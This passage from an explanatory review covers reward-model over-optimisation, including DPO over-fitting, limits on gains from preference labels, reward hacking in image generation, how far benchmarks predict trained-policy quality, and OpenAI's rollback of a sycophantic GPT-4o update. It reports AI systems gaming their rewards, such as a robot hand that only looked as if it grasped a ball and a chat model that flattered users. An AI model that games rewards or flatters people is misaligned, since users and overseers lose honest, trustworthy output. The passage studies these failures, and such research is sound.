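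### The same pattern without a separate judge

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same preference pairs. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, while DPO's keeps falling as the gap widens.

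The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the researchers loosened the constraint on divergence. With loose constraints, most models performed best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

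Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't show which formula is right.

DPO may over-optimise because its loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the responses in each pair. Both probabilities can fall during training, and the policy can then give more probability to responses that nobody has labelled. The learned preference for long summaries also contributes, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

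### How much improvement a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one for a simplified setting. It contains a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. An annotator compares M pairs of responses, and a policy uses the labels to choose among the suitable ones, with a divergence of at most K nats from a starting policy that ignores quality. The average gain in gold reward then satisfies

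gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The "min" selects the smaller of the two quantities. When K is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the labels. When the logarithm is smaller, the labels limit the maximum gain, and moving the policy further cannot raise it.

The proof establishes the two limits separately. For the divergence limit, it uses a standard inequality. For any function f of the response, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the difference between a response's reward and the mean reward, where t is any positive number. For normally distributed rewards, the inequality becomes

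t × gain ≤ K + t²s²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the value that gives the tightest limit, t = √(2K)/s, yields gain ≤ s√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so the policy can expect only average quality from them. At best, the labels identify the best of the 2pM suitable responses, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution is at most s√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 added inside the logarithm allows for falling back on an average response.

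The limit applies however the developer trains the judge, even when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues show that, for large budgets, comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses comes within a factor of √2 of the limit.

The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. The next table assumes that 1% of responses suit any given prompt (p = 0.01).

| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful K | Maximum gain | Equivalent best-of-n |
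|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.3 s | 550 samples |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9 s | 5,400 samples |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5 s | 54,000 samples |

Each tenfold increase in labels adds 2.3 nats to the useful budget. The first increase raises the maximum gain by 20%, and the second raises it by another 14%. With best-of-n, the developer must also generate ten times as many responses to use those 2.3 nats. The formula predicts that quality can't rise any higher beyond the useful budget, but it doesn't predict a fall.

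To test the effect of data, the researchers trained judges on M comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each judge then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached. For judges with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these highest scores, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

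A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%. It fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels for these small judges were noisy, but the square root fitted significantly better for larger judges with clean labels. The experiment therefore shows strongly diminishing returns, but gives weaker evidence for the exact formula. It measured the height of the peak and did not test whether the best divergence budget grows with log M, as it should under the theory.

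The curve fitted even though the real rewards did not exactly match the theory's assumption of a normal distribution. Scores for the four prompts that the researchers examined had longer tails on the low side. The researchers increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They left human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

### Why the judge's most extreme errors matter

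As n grows, best-of-n depends less on the judge's average accuracy and more on its accuracy on the responses it scores highest. The chance that the selected response comes from the top 1% by score is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for n = 4, 47% for n = 64 and 99% for n = 512. A fault confined to that 1% would barely change the judge's result on a benchmark that averages over all responses.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) treat a response's score as its true quality plus an error. They limit true quality to a fixed range, so a very high score must include a large error. Whether such a score is still good evidence of quality depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer.

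Suppose 20% of responses are correct, and a correct response has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0. A wrong response scores 6 if the error is 6, and a correct one does if the error is 5. With normally distributed errors, an error of 5 is hundreds of times as likely as an error of 6, so a response that scores 6 is almost certainly correct. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, an error of 5 is only about twice as likely, so a score of 6 is much weaker evidence that the response is correct. The table gives the probability that a response is correct for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

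| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 89% | 40% | 39% |
| 6 | 98% | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 40% | 23% |

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, the quality of the highest-scoring response keeps rising as the search gets longer. If they follow a Laplace distribution, where probability falls by a constant factor for each extra point of error, quality levels off. If they are heavy-tailed, quality rises at first but eventually falls back to average.

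Quality can even fall below average if the judge makes larger errors on bad responses than on good ones. The highest scores then go to bad responses that the judge greatly overrated, even if its errors are normally distributed. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, quality fell even though the judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

A test with a limited number of samples cannot rule out that quality would fall with more samples. In simulations of several heavy-tailed distributions with up to 512 samples, quality began to fall for the heaviest tails but was still rising for Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, even though in theory it must eventually fall there too.

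### Downturns in real sets of responses

Gui and colleagues then examined 13 reward models on the five checkable tasks in PPE, the benchmark described earlier, which gave 65 combinations of task and reward model. Each prompt had 32 responses, and the gold measure was whether the chosen response was correct.

In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions all came from MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one combination, Eurus-RM-7B on MBPP+, where it peaked at the best of two and was 5.9 percentage points lower at the best of 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0).

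Three other reward models made the choice of program worse from the start. Selecting with InternLM2-7B lowered accuracy by 17.1 points, with Starling-7B by 16.5 and with Nemotron-340B by 7.6. Nemotron is far larger than the others, so size alone did not prevent the problem. The results also depended on which language model had written the programs. The researchers did not establish why the reward models scored programs wrongly.

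They also ran a longer search on mathematics, with up to 256 answers per problem and four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, results showed no clear downturn with any of them. When they were given only the answers, results with one of them, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at four answers per problem on competition problems and fell 6.0 points by 256. The downturn was no longer clear when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed as much as the missing question.

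### Why these results differ from Gao and colleagues'

As optimisation increased, quality routinely declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments but rarely did in Gui and colleagues'. The two projects covered different parts of the optimisation curve and measured different things.

| | Gao and colleagues | Gui and colleagues, PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Gold measure | Score from a larger reward model | Correct or incorrect |
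| Largest search | 60,000 samples (10 nats) | 32 samples (2.5 nats) |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Judges | Trained for the experiment, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Released reward models, mostly with 7 billion parameters or more |

The sample counts alone could explain much of the difference. In the best-of-n example that peaks at 147 samples, an experiment that stopped at 32 would show only improvement. One that stopped at 256 would be barely past the peak, where the curve is almost flat.

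The choice of gold measure matters. If optimisation makes a mathematical solution long and repetitive but its final answer is still correct, a gold reward model may lower its score, while a program that checks the answer will not. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is close to the best possible method of choosing among samples if the goal is to win comparisons, but not if the goal is a high average reward. One terrible response can greatly lower an average but counts as only one lost comparison. A measure with two outcomes, such as correctness, behaves like a win rate.

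Reinforcement learning adds a risk that best-of-n selection does not have, because a policy in training can keep moving towards whatever the judge overrates. Best-of-n can only choose from what the original model writes, so its worst outcome is a bad sample from that model. Gui and colleagues' results are therefore reassuring about choosing among a few dozen answers to checkable questions, except in programming, but provide little evidence about long training runs or matters of taste.

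### What a stand-in for people can miss

Most of these curves use a model's judgments instead of human votes, for practical reasons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used GPT-4o because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. GPT-4o compared responses from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its choices into an Elo rating for each stage.

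An experiment that uses a stand-in for human raters can miss over-optimisation if the stand-in shares the judge's mistakes, such as giving extra credit for lists. The proxy and gold scores then rise together, so the experiment records an improvement that people might not see. Gao and colleagues list this kind of correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human preferences.

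Using a gold model in place of human raters can also exaggerate the loss of quality. Heavily optimised responses may be as unfamiliar to the gold model as they are to the judge, so a fall in the scores it gives could partly reflect its own errors. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Neither kind of gold model addresses the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the people giving the feedback chose what appeared to be success. A gold model trained on such choices would also give this behaviour a high score.

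### Human raters and optimised outputs since 2020

Later studies have used human ratings for the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They simulated optimisation by giving more weight to items with high proxy scores, then calculated how the average human rating changed. They proved that for small changes the gain is approximately

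gain = A d + B d²,

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with B in place of −b, but here it follows from a proof.

The first coefficient is

A = √2 × s × correlation between proxy scores and human ratings,

where s is the standard deviation of the human ratings. Aouad and colleagues' divergence limit, s√(2K), equals √2 × s × d. The initial gain is therefore that limit multiplied by the judge's correlation with people. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 delivers half of the largest possible gain at the start. The second coefficient depends mainly on how good the items with extreme scores are, so two judges with the same correlation can have different curves.

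Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gain on the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on A alone. But they tested divergences only up to 0.1 nats, while even choosing the better of two responses produces a divergence of 0.19 nats, and they make no forecast for strong optimisation. When they trained a model with DPO, it achieved about half of the ideal gain at the same divergence, as measured by a reward model rather than by people.

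Image generation has examples of much stronger optimisation, and the damage is often visible. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image model with HPSv2, a reward model that learned from people's choices between images. The score kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160, with heavily over-saturated colours. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found duplicated limbs, distorted objects and similarly garish colours after training with an HPS reward model. Their evidence came from automatic metrics and their own inspection of the images.

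Hong and colleagues also tested whether reward models give lower scores to images with such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, with one image that people had marked as free of visible faults and one with faults. The HPS reward model scored the faultless image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%. Optimising against a judge that is close to chance on distorted objects does almost nothing to teach the policy to avoid them.

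Quality can decline even when the reward model is trained on millions of human votes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes between pairs of images on the Arena website. When they optimised the image model FLUX.2-dev against it alone, the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then declined. They also trained a second model, Ideogram-4, with the same reward model plus a reward for rendering text correctly, and used an AI judge, Gemini-3.5-flash, to select the best of five stages of training. Even at the selected stage, the same judge preferred the trained model's images to the original's only 27% of the time.

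People voted on models from the same project, but only on versions trained with extra rewards for following the prompt, some of which also had checks for known faults. In blind comparisons on Arena, the final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 Elo points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, and its new score has a margin of error of 13 points. These votes show that people can prefer a heavily optimised model, but they don't measure how far people's opinion of a model falls when a developer optimises for votes alone.

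Human tests of reward hacking can be very small. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), one of its authors compared images for 30 prompts, and the training reward came from a text-recognition program rather than a model of human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier user studies of over-optimisation in language models. Stiennon and colleagues' experiment is still unusually direct because the same kind of labellers whose preferences trained the judge also rated policies on both sides of the peak.

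## Does a higher benchmark score for the judge mean a better trained model?

A higher score helps up to a point, but it doesn't reliably show which of several good judges will train the best model. Developers rely on benchmarks because training a model with each judge takes much more computing time. RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, according to Malik and colleagues, while each of their PPO runs used 16 GPUs for two days. Benchmarks can stand in for these training runs only if judges with higher scores also produce better policies, and researchers have rarely tested this with human votes on the final policies.

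### Nine judges and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested this in September 2024. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on the first RewardBench and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the prompts, responses and training settings the same for all nine, so only the reward model differed.

The researchers took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and added 1,000 questions from tests of knowledge and mathematics. The original model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and every reward model scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, the preferred response was the one that the judge scored highest, and the rejected response came from a randomly drawn place in the judge's ranking. The researchers used the same draw for every judge. They then used DPO to train a policy on each judge's 8,000 pairs.

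For six days, Chatbot Arena users compared answers from the nine policies, the original model and two other Llama models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They cast 12,190 votes, which gave each model about 2,000 comparisons. The table shows the resulting Arena scores, which work like Elo ratings, next to three measurements of each judge from the PPE benchmark.

| Judge | Human votes matched | Checkable pairs right | Correlation with voters' ranking of models | Arena score of trained policy (95% interval) |
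|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (original model) | | | | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
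| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though the differences are within the margin of error. Only the top four have intervals entirely above the original model's. A developer who picked one of these well-regarded judges at random would therefore more likely than not have seen no clear improvement from training.

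Training with the best judge raised the model's score by 38 points, enough to win about 55% of comparisons with the original model. That put the trained model within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family. After the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the trained model still led the original by 32 points.

Larger judges did not reliably produce better policies. Nemotron-340B, by far the largest, finished last. InternLM2-7B beat InternLM2-20B by 31 points, although the larger model was better at picking correct answers and matched nearly as many votes.

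### Which measurements predicted the votes

Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best general guide. Across the nine judges in the table, its correlation with the final Arena score is about 0.71, compared with about 0.60 for accuracy on checkable pairs and about 0.75 for accuracy on the mathematics problems alone. How closely a judge's ranking of models matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the final score (−0.05). Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked models more accurately than any of the other eight judges but matched the fewest individual votes, and the policy trained with it ended up near the bottom. Mistakes that average out in a ranking of models still go into the DPO training pairs.

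Frick and colleagues put the judges' accuracies in six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, on a common scale. They then compared summaries that emphasised each judge's best, typical or worst categories. The summaries that emphasised the worst categories predicted the votes best, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its judge is weak.

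Scores on the first RewardBench were negatively correlated with the votes. The researchers had selected the nine judges partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the remaining differences in score were small and may have reflected how well each judge suited that benchmark. The benchmark could still be useful for separating good judges from bad ones.

Nine judges are too few to settle which measurement is best. A correlation of 0.71 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues also compared a dozen measurements across many categories, so the best one would look good partly by luck. OffsetBias-8B matched fewer votes than seven of the other judges but still produced the fourth-best policy. The experiment used one starting model and one training method, and they warn that PPO may need different qualities in a judge.

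### RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their own benchmark predict how well a judge performs in two uses. For best-of-n, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained only by imitation, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, factual questions, reasoning and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models picked the response it rated highest for each prompt, and the researchers scored the picks.

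A judge's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the outputs it picked. The factuality score correlated most strongly with the results. The mathematics score was a particularly good predictor of how well a judge picked mathematical solutions and, less obviously, computer programs.

Two features of the test make a high correlation easier to get. The 113 judges covered a wide range of scores, and telling poor judges from good ones is easier than ranking the best. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses. When they tried stronger models, most of the 16 responses were correct, so the judges had less to distinguish. The gold measure was mostly success on checkable tasks and included no human votes.

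### PPO results level off

For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They tested the policies on nine sets of tasks, on which the starting model averaged 54.1 and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table shows a selection. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different tasks, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

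| Judge's starting model | Judge's training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
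| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the judges were Tulu models trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy was trained with a judge that scored only 55.6. The benchmark was useful for identifying judges bad enough to spoil training, but not for ranking the acceptable ones.

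Malik and colleagues reported results from the best stage of each training run. If one judge's policy declined late in training and another's did not, their results would not show the difference. The level scores are therefore evidence only about policies stopped at the right moment, and a developer needs a trustworthy outside measure to identify that moment.

Judges from a different starting model did much worse in PPO. The judge with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also made the best choices in best-of-16, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A judge trained on reversed labels, with a benchmark score of 21.9, produced a policy that did about as well, scoring 54.2. The pattern held in repeat runs with a weaker KL penalty. A mismatch in prompts caused a smaller loss. Judges trained only on the Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

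The mismatch was fairly subtle, because Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. The researchers did not establish why it mattered. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank responses from their own starting model higher than other reward models did. This tendency could pull a policy towards another model's style, but the PPO runs don't test that explanation. Only three judges in the experiment had a different starting model, and a judge from a different model family is not always a problem. In the Chatbot Arena test, InternLM2-7B was used to train a Llama policy with DPO and finished third.

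Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's training recipe to their own models instead of downloading the judge itself.

### Better scores but worse training data

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem in *ActiveUltraFeedback* when choosing a judge to label preference pairs. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was then at the top of RewardBench 2. Qwen 3 235B, a general language model prompted to rate responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, scored lower. But in early experiments, policies trained on Skywork's labels were significantly worse, so the researchers used Qwen. They don't explain the difference or give figures for it, so this example doesn't show how large the problem is.

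In their main experiment, which they report with full figures, the researchers made several sets of preference pairs and used each set twice, once to train a reward model and once to train a policy with DPO. If judges' benchmark scores were a good guide to training, the data that produced the best reward model should also have produced the best policy.

| How the researchers chose and labelled pairs | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average on four benchmarks |
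|---|---|---|
| Always prefer Qwen 3 32B's answer to Qwen 3 0.6B's | 39.0% | 64.3% |
| Random pair, labelled by the judge | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| Pair with the most uncertain outcome, labelled by the judge | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, labelled by the judge | 62.9% | 62.6% |

The data that produced the worst reward model also produced the best policy. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits from clear differences in quality, while a reward model needs variety to judge unfamiliar responses. Data that always compares the same two models has clear differences in quality but lacks variety.

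The result is less general than it looks. Much of the top policy's lead over other methods came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the better response. Its advantage also disappeared with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. Choosing pairs with the largest plausible gap worked well for both purposes, so the two don't always conflict.

### Agreement across prompts and within them

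One reason for the gap between benchmarks and training is that a judge's scores can show which prompts get good answers without showing which answer to a prompt is best. In this invented example, quality and the judge's scores both run from 1 to 10.

| Prompt | Quality of A | Quality of B | Judge's score for A | Judge's score for B | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | B |
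| Moderate | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Hard | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | B |

Across all six responses, the correlation between quality and the judge's scores is 0.92, but it comes entirely from the difference between easy and hard prompts. When the judge compares responses to the same prompt, it picks the worse one every time.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models of similar ability. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100 as a prompted judge, and reference scores stored with the dataset served as the gold measure. The study summarises a judge's usefulness as

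recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks).

A perfect judge recovers 100% of the possible gain, and random choice recovers 0%. In the invented example, the judge's picks average 5, random picks average 5.5 and the best picks average 6, so the judge recovers −100%.

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only at 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. About three quarters of the variation in its scores, and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts. GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain and picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

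Ties caused much of the trouble. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of pairs, leaving the choice between them to chance. Asking it to compare two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were very easy, which inflates both recovery figures. Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test, where the judge chose among four responses and the results accounted for the computing used.

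Melikidze and colleagues found a way to separate close responses that takes less compute. Their judge rates each response with a single digit from 1 to 5, and they average the possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 60% chance to 4 and a 40% chance to 5, the response scores 4.4. Using this average instead of the digit the judge writes cut ties from 14.7% to zero and raised the judge's RewardBench 2 score from 69.8% to 74.4%. Letting the judge reason first removed most of the benefit, because it then usually put all the probability on one digit.

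Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge did worse within prompts than across them, but the overall correlation still ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. It was therefore more misleading about how useful each judge would be than about which to choose. A developer can also raise the overall correlation without improving the judge's choices. Rescaling the scores to fit the reference values better raised it by 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because rescaling doesn't reorder the responses.

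Pairwise accuracy avoids the main problem, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. It can still be misleading if the pairs are too easy. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

These tests involve a single choice among finished responses and no training, so their results apply directly to best-of-n but only by analogy to reinforcement learning.

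### Scores that barely differ

A judge can rank every response correctly and still be a poor source of rewards for reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, which means that the judge's scores differ little among the responses the policy writes to one prompt. Almost any change to the policy then leaves the average reward nearly the same, so training is slow however accurate the judge is.

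A simplified policy shows why. Suppose it chooses among a fixed set of responses, and training can adjust a separate number z(y) for each response y, which raises or lowers that response's probability π(y). The effect of a small increase in z(y) on the average reward is

slope for y = π(y) × [r(y) − average reward].

Squaring the slopes and adding them up gives

sum of π(y)² × [r(y) − average reward]² ≤ sum of π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]².

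The inequality holds because no probability is greater than 1. The right-hand side is the reward variance, so the overall slope can't exceed the standard deviation of the judge's scores.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give two responses, A and B, and A is better. One judge scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both judges always rank the better response higher. The slope for A is its probability times the amount its score exceeds the average, so it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the first judge and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the second, 40 times as steep. If the second judge instead swaps the scores on one prompt in ten, its average slope towards the better response is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16, still 32 times that of the first judge, which is always right.

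The variance of a judge's scores depends on the policy as well as the judge, so the best judge for one starting model may not be the best for another. If a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 when half of the policy's attempts are correct, but only 0.01 when one in 10,000 is correct. In the second case, a less accurate judge that gives partial credit to promising attempts could train the policy faster.

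The problem is smaller if the training algorithm rescales rewards. With GRPO, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have the same effect as 0.9 and 0.1, but the rescaling also enlarges random errors in the scores. Best-of-n and the DPO pairs in the Chatbot Arena experiment depend only on the order of the scores. Reward variance therefore can't explain those results, but it may help to explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

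Razin and colleagues point out another limit of benchmark accuracy. During reinforcement learning, a judge scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Its accuracy on these may be quite different from its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses to other prompts.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, but some mistakes do much more harm than others. For example, 100 responses to one prompt form 4,950 pairs. A judge that ranks them perfectly except for putting the worst response first gets 99 pairs wrong. A second judge that only reverses the order of the worst 14 responses gets 91 wrong. Both are right about 98% of the time, but in best-of-100 sampling, the first judge selects the worst response and the second selects the best.

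In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured policy regret, the gap in performance between a policy optimised against an imperfect judge and one optimised against the gold reward. The gold reward came from a reward model rather than from people. They made ten judges of different quality by reversing different shares of the training labels, then used them for best-of-n and PPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

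More accurate judges generally led to better policies, but Wen and colleagues found large differences in regret between judges of similar accuracy. As in the RewardBench 2 experiments, accuracy was more strongly related to policy quality for best-of-n than for PPO. Under heavy optimisation, some judges led to over-optimisation while others of similar accuracy did not.

The design of the test set affected how well accuracy predicted regret. The quality ranks of the two responses in a test pair mattered more than which model had written them. Accuracy in a category predicted best-of-n results better in that category than in others. Rewording the test prompts weakened the relationship between accuracy and regret, especially for PPO. For a fixed labelling budget, Wen and colleagues got better predictions by adding responses to each prompt than by adding prompts.

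### Choosing a measurement for each use

The results above suggest a different test for each use of a judge.

| Use | Most relevant measurement | What to check in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking whole models | Correlation with people's ranking of the models | Enough prompts per model for random errors to cancel |
| Filtering data with one score threshold | Correlation with quality across prompts | The same mix of prompts as the data |
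| Best-of-n | Recovery, or how often the judge picks the best response | Several responses of similar quality from the policy itself |
| Making pairs for DPO | Pairwise accuracy on human votes, including the weakest category | Prompts like those in training |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | Adequate accuracy and a wide enough spread of scores, then a trial run | Responses from the starting policy, and a judge from the same model family |

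The evidence is strongest for best-of-n. A developer can use RewardBench 2 to narrow down the candidate judges, then compare the remaining ones on the responses they will have to choose between. Landesberg estimates that choosing the best of four responses becomes worthwhile when the correlation within prompts reaches about 0.4, though that figure comes from one dataset.

For DPO, the evidence that pairwise accuracy on human votes predicts the quality of the trained model comes mainly from nine trained policies. For PPO, no benchmark score has predicted which of several reasonable judges will work best. A developer can use benchmarks to rule out bad judges and a small sample of the policy's responses to find judges whose scores barely vary. Choosing among the rest requires short training runs, after which people or a program that checks answers evaluate the resulting policies.

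## What has training on learned rewards done to commercial models and to the people rating them?

People's opinions are the usual final check on a trained policy, but people can make the same mistakes as the automatic judge. OpenAI has described a release in which user tests missed a fault that training had rewarded. It has also described a reward that gave several of its models a strange habit, which took months to trace.

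### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains these models with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

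Changing the weights can have this effect even if no single reward is badly wrong. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward from user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With 30% of the weight on user feedback, the frank answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.62. With 50%, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

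A thumbs-up also contains less information than a preference label, because the user rates one response without seeing an alternative. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The training reward presumably came from a model that predicted users' reactions, though OpenAI does not describe one.

The company had run several checks before the release.

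| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed datasets, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |
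| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

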